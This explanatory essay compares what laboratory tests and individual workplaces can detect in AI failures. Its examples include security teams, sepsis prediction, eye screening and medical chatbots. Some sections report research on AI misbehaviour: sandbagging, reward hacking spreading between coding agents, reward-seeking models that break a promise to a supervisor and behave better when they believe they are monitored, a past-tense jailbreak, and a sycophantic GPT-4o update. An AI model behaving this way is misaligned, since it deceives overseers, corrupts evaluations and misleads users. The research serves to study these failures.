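Some security work needs little local knowledge. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding what they were seeing and building context. A general model can often explain an unfamiliar command without knowing which company's computer ran it.

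Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026), in *Toss If Perishable*, based a training course on skills that an analyst can take to another job. They concluded from conversations with practitioners that some skills, such as knowing the features of one SOC's tools, "perish" when analysts stop using them. Others last, such as deciding how to begin an investigation, what data to look for and how the evidence fits together. Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi had made a similar distinction between domain expertise and situated expertise.

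To teach the lasting skills, the researchers built a small company network, attacked it, and simplified the resulting logs so that students could read them without the tools of a security operations center. They recruited 25 students for five sessions. After a short lecture, the students received a description of the problem and had to request any further data they wanted. In most sessions, they explained each request to a researcher in person.

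In the first scenario, an intruder forged login credentials to reach a colleague's files. Seven of the 16 students understood the full incident. The second scenario, a ransomware attack, was so much harder that this scoring would have marked every student's work as incomplete, so the researchers dropped it. One student looked for discrepancies in the logs using a method learned outside security, in earlier training in debits and credits.

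Besides reasoning, the students relied on a network diagram, a list of employees and a policy stating who could use which machines and files. An important clue in the first scenario was access that this policy did not allow. The researchers had taken away the tools but supplied the local knowledge on paper. Transferable reasoning could work here because someone had already written down what was normal at the imaginary company.

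The study does not establish that the skills transfer, because it had no comparison group and the researchers did not follow the students into a real SOC. Students who came back for the second scenario found it more manageable than newcomers did, but they attributed this to familiarity with the format.

### What moved and what stayed

Writing knowledge down and getting it out of the organization turned out to be separate problems.

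| Knowledge | Did anyone write it down? | Did it leave the site? |
|---|---|---|
| What to find out about an alert | Yes, in 13 steps | Yes, Kersten and colleagues published them |
| Examples of useful log searches | Yes, after the analysts received instructions to contribute | No, they stayed in the company's own tool |
| When to abandon a line of inquiry | Yes, in the assistant's instructions | No, the instructions were too sensitive to publish |
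| How common tunnels are on the network | Only after the assistant had rated them as uncertain | Yes, Banstola and colleagues published the explanation |
| How much a clean reputation should count against a matching rule | No general rule | No |

People could have stated most of the knowledge that moved slowly or not at all, but they were too busy to write it down, had to keep it confidential, or did not realize that anyone needed it. The most likely exception is how analysts weighed conflicting evidence, which may have been tacit in Polanyi's sense, meaning that they could not fully put it into words. But nobody asked them to try, and they might not have agreed with one another.

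A laboratory that had asked the university to describe its network would probably not have heard about the tunnels. They were simple to explain and not especially secret, but the analysts had little reason to mention them until the assistant kept getting stuck on them.

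## What laboratories and single organizations can each detect

A laboratory that had never heard about the university's tunnels could not have put them in a test. But the university's analysts used the assistant on only 108 tickets in about three months, so they had almost no chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks.

### A model of detection

The following model is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. An AI system carries out tasks, called runs, each in some context, such as a type of request or a step in a company's procedures.

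failures found = runs × the sum over contexts of (share of runs in that context × failure rate there × chance that someone recognizes the failure)

Suppose a company still sends some purchases through an old approval step. This step is involved in 1 percent of the tasks the company gives an AI agent, and the agent fails 20 percent of those. If the company gives the agent 5,000 tasks a month, 50 will involve the step and the agent will fail about 10 of them. A laboratory that tests the agent only on tasks without the step will see none of these failures, however many tasks it runs.

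Suppose another failure occurs once in every 100,000 tasks, wherever anyone uses the system. The company has about a 5 percent chance of encountering it in a given month and would wait 20 months on average to see it. A laboratory that runs a million tasks will almost certainly encounter it, probably about ten times.

| Failure | Who is looking | Runs | Failures expected | Chance of at least one |
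|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | Company, one month | 5,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| Approval step | Laboratory that leaves out the step | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Approval step | Laboratory that includes it every time | 20 | 4 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Company, one month | 5,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Laboratory | 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

A laboratory would need only 20 runs to be fairly sure of seeing the failure if it knew about the company's approval step, which is the only information it lacks.

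The table assumes that somebody recognizes every failure. If the company's staff recognize only one approval failure in ten, their chance of noticing any in a month drops to about 64 percent. If they all think the agent is supposed to skip the step, they will notice none. The laboratory also has trouble recognizing failures, because nobody can read a million outputs. If an automatic scorer catches one in a hundred of the rare failures, the laboratory has only about a 10 percent chance of finding any. The laboratory's larger volume therefore helps most with failures that a program can detect.

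Two hundred companies of this size would also handle a million tasks a month between them. About ten of the rare failures would occur, but most companies would see none. Unless the companies shared their records, one that saw a failure would have nothing to compare it with and could easily dismiss it as a fluke.

The model leaves out how much harm a failure does and how many false alarms people raise while looking for it. It also uses the same failure rate for a given context in tests and in real use, though the two rates may differ.

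### The evaluation gap

A system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap." Part of the gap comes from tests that don't measure what they are meant to. For example, models can often answer multiple-choice questions through shortcuts, which inflates their scores. Researchers have also observed models doing worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern known as sandbagging. A laboratory could therefore include the right context in its tests and still get the wrong failure rate.

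Even a sound benchmark may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. In another, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real medical interactions. Testers also can't anticipate everything users will do. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense got around some models' safety training.

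None of these failures depends on a particular organization. A warm-sounding model gives bad medical advice to people everywhere, and anyone can rephrase a request in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues conclude from the warmth study that some harms surface only during deployment, but the study found this one by comparing versions of a model. Existing benchmarks had missed it because they tested for the wrong things. The evaluation gap is good evidence that laboratory tests miss important failures, but much weaker evidence that local knowledge would have caught them.

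In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) compare current AI evaluation to a clinical trial, which tests a drug under controlled conditions. They argue that AI lacks an equivalent of epidemiology, which tracks what happens when many different people use the drug. Benchmarks can't show a company's chief information officer how a language model will change work there. Local pilot studies can, but they rarely record their findings in a common format, so it is hard to tell whether two sites have seen the same problem. Schwartz and Waters have an interest in this diagnosis because they represent a forum that runs evaluations for sponsoring organizations, but the diagnosis fits the example of the 200 companies well.

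An AI laboratory can run more tasks than one of its customers will in years. At 5,000 tasks a month, the company in the example would need almost 17 years to reach a million. The medical comparison does not hold in this respect, because a drug trial involves far fewer people than will eventually take the drug, so rare side effects often appear only after approval.

### How testers decide that a test resembles the world

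Testers have to decide which features of the world a test should include. Sociologists have studied these decisions since the 1980s, mostly in weapons and aviation. *Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) reviews this work, including Trevor Pinch's argument that tests are to technology what experiments are to science. Harry Collins and Pinch later wrote about the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers had disagreed about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold. They say the crucial question is "how similar is the test to the actual use?" (quoted in UNC Charlotte's *The Naked Launch*).

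Donald MacKenzie's 1989 study "From Kwajalein to Armageddon?" examined tests of US nuclear missiles, which flew from California to the Marshall Islands but in a war would have flown toward the Soviet Union. An article in The New York Review of Books describes a dispute over "bias", the distance between the center of a cluster of missiles and the center of the target. Missiles can land close together and all miss by the same distance. If such an error arises only on the wartime route, more flights to the Marshall Islands will not reveal it, just as more laboratory runs will not reveal the approval failure.

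MacKenzie concluded that logic and physical reality cannot fully explain why people accept most test results as fact, because someone could always object that the test differed from real use. Qualified practitioners settle whether to accept a result partly through shared conventions about what counts as an adequate test. These conventions can be good, but they can also hide an assumption that all the practitioners share.

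The US Federal Aviation Administration has had to defend its conventions for testing jet engines by firing dead birds into them from a cannon. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes the requirements. An engine must cope with one four-pound bird, or one eight-pound bird if the engine is very large. It must also keep running after a volley of eight 1.5-pound birds and another of sixteen three-ounce birds. The rules specify the birds' weight but not their species, so a chicken can stand in for a duck or a gull. After a cormorant badly damaged an engine in 2004, the airline's spokesperson said cormorants were "chunkier, meatier" and had more bones.

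Critics have also objected that the cannon fires the birds at 200 knots, although aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replied that the slower speed puts more stress on the blades, which the pilots' association called an unproven assumption. The number of birds is questionable too. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, and the tests never fire several large birds at once, although geese fly in flocks. Yet Downer also points out that engines routinely take in birds without trouble and that flying is very safe, so a test can differ from real conditions in many ways and still be good enough.

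It is hard to know in advance which differences matter. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), Downer calls this the "problem of relevance", because a potentially infinite number of factors might affect a result and testers can control only some of them. In 1988, the fuselage of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 failed in flight over Hawaii because of a combination of manufacturing flaws, a particular arrangement of rivets and the salty air of the Pacific islands. Neither the designers' experiments nor the safety tests for regulators had included that combination. Any airline that flew such planes between Pacific islands might have encountered the same failure, so the missing context was a type of use rather than the habits of one company.

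In Downer's other main example, researchers found the problem in a laboratory. A German company had altered a common soil bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol. Initial safety tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon added the bacterium to living soil with wheat growing in it, the plants died within two weeks. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous the bacterium would have been outdoors, and the lead researcher withdrew a claim that US regulators had formally approved field trials. But the Oregon researchers could find the problem without a farm once they realized that living soil might matter.

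Testers can also have reasons to keep a test easy. *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) examines a US system that tries to destroy incoming warheads by colliding with them. In the flight tests, the defenders usually knew when and from where the target would come, and the target carried a satellite positioning device or a radio beacon. After two early flights, the program's managers switched to fewer and simpler decoys. The Pentagon's test director told Congress that the interceptor could easily tell these decoys from the target.

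Supporters of the missile defense system wanted to deploy it early so that the military could learn by using it. Spinardi found that the tests became less demanding after deployment, because the agency in charge needed successes to show Congress and the public after several failures. Routine operation could not make up for the easier tests, since nobody was firing missiles at the United States. Deployment reveals only the failures that field conditions trigger. AI developers may feel a similar pressure to produce good results, but a history of missile defense is not evidence that they do.

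Tests outside the laboratory can also fail to resemble the conditions they are meant to represent. Marres and Stark argue that many modern tests deliberately change the social setting where they take place. If a company tries out an AI assistant for three months, its staff may reorganize their work around it, as the university's analysts did when they rewrote their assistant's instructions. The results would then describe the reorganized workplace rather than the one that existed before the trial.

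Testers who ask for a "representative" test may want different things. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find that the word can mean typical, proportionate to the population, or broad in coverage. A typical task at the company in the example does not involve the approval step. A random sample of 1,000 tasks would include about ten that do, and would give a fair estimate of the overall failure rate. A test designed for coverage would deliberately include the step. This is the quickest way to find the failure, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens. A laboratory can aim for coverage only of things it has thought of or been told about.

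### Cheating that spreads between agents

When several explanations fit the same failure, a laboratory can also repeat a task and change one thing at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used this method to study whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, and recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

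Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. In nearly all the experiments, one of the tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited agents from tailoring their code to the tests and required them to stop and explain if they could not finish properly. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer for the faulty test's input.

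When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Another experiment traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Cheating rose to 44 percent among agents working alone when they received that sentence, and fell to 6 percent among team agents with an empty record when they did not. A company that observed only its own teams of agents could easily have blamed teamwork for the cheating.

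In the live teams, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Seeing the cheat may not explain the whole difference, because a problem that led one agent to cheat may also have led its teammates to cheat. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record and varied what else the agents saw. The next table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the most heavily tested model.

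| What Vaid added | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record | 44% | 96% |
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's warning about an unlabeled cheat | 64% | 21% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. They may have treated acceptance as permission, but the record also showed them code that passed the faulty test, which no correct solution could pass.

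Vaid concludes that tests of single agents miss this kind of failure and that evaluators should let agents see one another's graded work. The missing context is again general, so a laboratory can add a shared record without knowing anything about a particular company.

A company would already have the shared record, but it might not recognize the cheating. Vaid knew which test was faulty, so any code that passed it was suspect. A company that had not discovered the faulty test would record the same code as a success and the honest code as a failure.

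The experiments can't show how common this is at work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem, and about 80 percent of the agents used one model. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating also varied by problem. In networks of 256 agents, it spread to as many as 30 percent of agents on one problem, but all 3,055 agents given a second problem followed the rules.

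Anthropic gives a similar warning about failures its own researchers find in audits. How worrying a failure is depends on whether a similar setup could arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. The company also advises caution about its frequency estimates, because its researchers were deliberately searching for interesting failures. Someone who knows a workplace can better judge whether a setup like the one in an audit could arise there.

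### Models that side with their grader

Some failures may leave no sign in ordinary use. Developers train many models with reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automatic, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. If the grader rewards the intended behavior, the two kinds of model behave identically, so an organization could use one for years without finding out which kind it had.

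Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company style guides and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated:

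grader gap = how often the model used the style when it believed the grader preferred it − how often it used the style when it believed the users did

A large positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. The researchers first tried changing the model's beliefs about one party at a time, but when it learned what one party wanted, it often inferred that the others wanted it too, so it might have been trying to please any of them. Giving the parties conflicting preferences removed that ambiguity.

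To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified each model's favored party. The researchers also measured a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. That model's grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

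Højmark and colleagues then examined checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The documents for this test described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

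| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, but someone who saw only the 9 percent might have judged it the more honest of the two. The researchers could discover this dependence only because they could change that belief. Customers usually can't retrain two copies of a commercial model, and they never receive its early checkpoints. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, recommends looking for reward-seeking during training as well as after deployment.

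The results apply to coding tasks and to checkpoints without safety training, not to the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers tried to make the documents about each party equally persuasive, but they could not rule out differences they had overlooked. They did not study whether reward-seeking had harmed anyone in a workplace.

A reward-seeking model may score well on a safety test by behaving in ways it believes the grader will reward. Its failure rate could then be close to zero in the laboratory but much higher on the same tasks in a workplace where it detects no grader. Controlled laboratory experiments on the model's beliefs can expose this problem, but ordinary safety tests may not.

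### Where the comparison with security teams holds and fails

Several lessons from security operations centers (SOCs) carry over to AI reasonably well. Who has to approve a purchase varies by organization, as does which machine is the company's scanner. Vaid could count the cheats because of the faulty tests, just as Lincoln Laboratory could count missed attacks because it had planted them. Experience in both fields also gives testers reason to ask local staff what normally happens before deciding what to include.

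The most important difference is monitoring. A SOC has sensors that raise alerts and staff who review them. Few organizations have anything comparable for AI failures. If an agent skips an approval step, the purchase may go through unnoticed because the employee who requested it has other work to do. Bengio and colleagues report that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well current AI risk management works. Schwartz and Waters similarly argue that leaders lack reliable evidence of what AI systems do in their own organizations.

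Evidence from SOCs therefore probably overstates what a typical organization would detect. In the model, the company's advantage came from its ten approval failures a month. Without monitoring, the chance of anyone recognizing them could be low enough to remove most of that advantage. Even the supercomputing center's network alerts missed some successful attacks.

SOCs also look mainly for outside attackers, who choose their targets and try to avoid detection. An agent that mishandles an old form is not hiding anything, so its failures should be easier to find once somebody looks. Reward-seeking models may be an exception. Højmark and colleagues count a deployment monitor as a kind of grader, so such a model might behave better wherever it believes it is monitored. An organization that installed monitoring could then see fewer failures without having removed their cause.

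One SOC's knowledge of its own scanner is of little use to other SOCs, but many organizations use the same few AI models. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one of these models can spread to every application built on it. A laboratory that finds and fixes the fault can therefore protect all those applications at once.

To detect misuse, some AI developers monitor how people use their models. Depending on what customers allow them to see, they may observe a very large number of real tasks across many organizations, which neither a testing laboratory nor a single customer can do. They might even have a record of every purchase in which an agent skipped the old approval step. But unless the company had told them the step was still required, they would have no reason to think anything had gone wrong.

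## AI failures that surfaced in particular workplaces

Hospitals have better evidence of AI failures than most organizations because they record what happened to each patient. Researchers can later compare an AI system's warnings with what the patients turned out to have. This is why several of the best-documented systems that did well in one setting and badly in another come from medicine, including two that are older than today's chatbots.

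### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save the patient. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, developed a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing would get 0.5. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

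Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical center and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*).

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference between claimed and observed accuracy to what Epic had measured. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and Epic's test could not show whether the model would have helped them notice it. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control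 and Prevention use, and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so some of the warnings probably repeated what the staff knew.

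Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the Michigan hospitalizations, or 70 in every 1,000. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the model's detection rate in the study as 33 percent, which means it caught about 23 of those 70 cases. It raised alerts on nearly 200 patients to do so. Ward staff could have noticed the false alerts, about seven for each correct one. The 47 missed cases would have been harder to notice, because no alert drew attention to them. The researchers found both kinds of error in the records.

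Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Singh also said that the weakness of billing codes was well recognized. Finding this problem took expertise in medical data and access to a hospital's records, but apparently no special knowledge of how Michigan worked.

The Epic sepsis model's performance varied by hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse results at centers with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first model's area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external tests.

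### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. For each system, they calculated the score at which an alert would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
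|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The revised model did better than the first one at every site. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, which was a fair guide to the average hospital but not to where a hospital should set its alert threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, possibly far fewer. With Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would have caught more cases, but its staff would have received more alerts. Part of the difference may come from local adjustments, since each health system was effectively running its own version of the model.

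Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins before patients reach the hospital. At Emory, 72 percent of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39 percent at Michigan. The Michigan and Oregon data also came only from large specialist centers, whose patients tend to be more complicated.

The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. How many patients this affects depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws blood and runs the test. At Michigan, the excluded patients made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases. A hospital that looked only at the area under the curve would not learn that the model had no reliable score for so many of its sepsis patients.

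The study also counted sepsis only in patients who eventually had a culture taken and received antibiotics, so it left out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. Alerts could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that then made the alerts look correct. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the new model came into use, which suggests this effect was small.

The number of alerts remains a problem. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Hiding repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate, as is also true of suppression in a security operations center. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. By August 2025, organizations running 731 hospitals were using the revised model, while more than 100 organizations still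 used the original.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists, who could take ten weeks to reply. Google developed a system that could, in principle, return a result in ten minutes.

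An earlier study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested the system on photographs from Thailand's own screening program. The system detected 97 percent of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74 percent for human graders, and raised slightly more false alarms. But all 25,326 images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge, so the test could not show what would happen to patients whose photographs were unclear.

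Google's researchers then watched nurses use the system at 11 clinics over eight months and interviewed them. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinics with few resources had difficulty producing images of the quality the system required. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

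Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit it. The system also had to upload every image. At one clinic with a slow connection, where patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., a nurse said staff could screen only ten people in the first two hours.

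Nurses and patients noticed the problem, and the researchers learned of it by being there. The developers had set the system to reject doubtful images to protect its accuracy, so by their measure a rejection was a sensible precaution. Someone could recognize it as a failure only by knowing how the extra trip burdened the patient.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team's first remedy was to change the study's rules rather than the model. Under the new rules, eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. When the system worked well, it also let nurses refer patients sooner.

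In Thailand's national program to screen for diabetic eye disease, an AI system's diagnoses were more reliable than the process around them. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the system was 94.7 percent accurate for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients, with specialists checking every image. But the clinics referred 31.5 percent of the patients, some for disease and others because of unreadable images or poor eyesight.

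### Eye screening since then

By 2025, an AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked the system's results on a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites. The system detected 97 percent of severe cases among the readable images. It rated the four it missed as moderate, so those patients still got a referral. The researchers, some of whom worked for Google or its sister company Verily, left out images on which the graders couldn't agree.

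Rejected images were still a problem. The system called 20.9 percent of the images unreadable, while human graders rejected 13.1 percent. It rejected about a third of the images from patients over 60. Brant and colleagues suspect that older patients more often have clouded eyes or pupils that don't open fully, so poor lighting in Thai clinics was probably only part of the explanation. The researchers say each institution could in principle choose how strict the system should be, since a clinic with a specialist on site can handle more referrals than one whose patients have to travel.

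The right setting is hard to judge from the number of rejections alone. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested another system on 686 eyes at an Indian community health center. The system accepted all but four of the images, although human graders considered 50 unreadable. It also detected only 26.5 percent of cases of diabetic macular edema, a swelling in the part of the retina used for detailed vision. Nurses annoyed by rejected images might well have preferred this system, with no easy way of knowing about the cases it missed.

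Results also vary a great deal between sites. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of eye-screening systems in use, found that 3 to 24 percent of images were unreadable in several studies. In another study, the AI rejected 36 percent of images, while the ophthalmologist rejected 16 percent. Even a correct referral helps only if the patient goes to the appointment. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that giving patients in Rwanda immediate AI-supported results raised attendance from 39.6 to 51.5 percent, so almost half still didn't see a specialist.

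### Medical chatbots with and without the public

Language models can also do well on medical cases by themselves but badly when people use them. The Science News article *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a randomized study of this that Bean, Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford published in February 2026. The researchers first gave written scenarios covering ten medical conditions directly to GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3. They then randomly assigned almost 1,300 volunteers to work through the scenarios with one of these models or by any other method, usually a search engine.

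| | Models alone | People using the models | People using search engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the condition | 95% | Under 35% | Over 40% |
| Chose the right action, such as calling a doctor | Over 56% | About 44% | Not given |

Without the comparison with search engines, 35 percent might have seemed respectable for people without medical training. From the models' scores alone, a chatbot would have seemed a much better choice than a search engine.

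Volunteers tended to reveal information a little at a time, and some ignored a correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording also changed the advice they received. Two people described symptoms of a type of stroke caused by bleeding around the brain. One told GPT-4o they had suddenly developed "the worst headache ever" and got the correct advice to seek help immediately. The other mentioned a "terrible headache" and got potentially fatal advice to rest in a dark room for a possible migraine.

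The study falls between a laboratory evaluation and a field test. The users were ordinary people, but they weren't ill and were describing a fictional patient's symptoms. Someone who had the headache might have described it more fully, or panicked and left out more. The models date from 2024, so the gap may be a different size with current ones. Still, the researchers found the problem without going into a clinic or workplace, just by recruiting the kind of people who would use the system.

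### Warmer models with the same scores

Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study of warm-sounding models. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found the models' errors using sets of test questions, most of which were already widely used.

Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version. On plain questions, the warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on a medical test, 8.4 on a test of common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, less than the widely quoted range of 10 to 30.

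The errors didn't show up on a test of school mathematics, and on a test of general knowledge they showed up only with the smallest model. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only those three tests would have concluded that the training had done little harm.

Making the questions more like real conversations revealed more. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and saying it was probably London. A laboratory can add such sentences to thousands of questions automatically.

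To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These versions did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The researchers also instructed the two models to be warm, which caused similar but smaller and less consistent problems.

That last result matters for local deployment because a company may tell its customer service chatbot to be warm and sympathetic, and the developer won't have tested the model with those exact instructions. The instructions could make the chatbot less reliable without the company noticing. But many companies probably write similar instructions, so a developer could test a typical version without knowing about any particular company.

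### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

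OpenAI had tested the GPT-4o update on prepared questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, with some on sensitive subjects such as suicide. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and tracking their ratings, preferences and usage. The results generally looked good. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

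OpenAI also asked experienced staff to spend time talking to the model. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against positive test results and users' approval, and it decided to release the update.

The release reached everyone on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

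Like the security analysts who said that the developers' traffic felt normal, the testers made a judgment they couldn't fully explain. The testers were right, but it is hard to say how much such impressions should count in general, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If this happens often, blocking a release every time would delay many good updates. These testers also worked at OpenAI, and their knowledge came from experience with the company's models and its written principles for model behavior, not from a workplace where people used the model.

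OpenAI's A/B test tried the update on real users, but the results were misleadingly favorable. OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and it used the same kind of ratings in the A/B test. A flattering model would tend to do well in both training and testing. Testing the update on more users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

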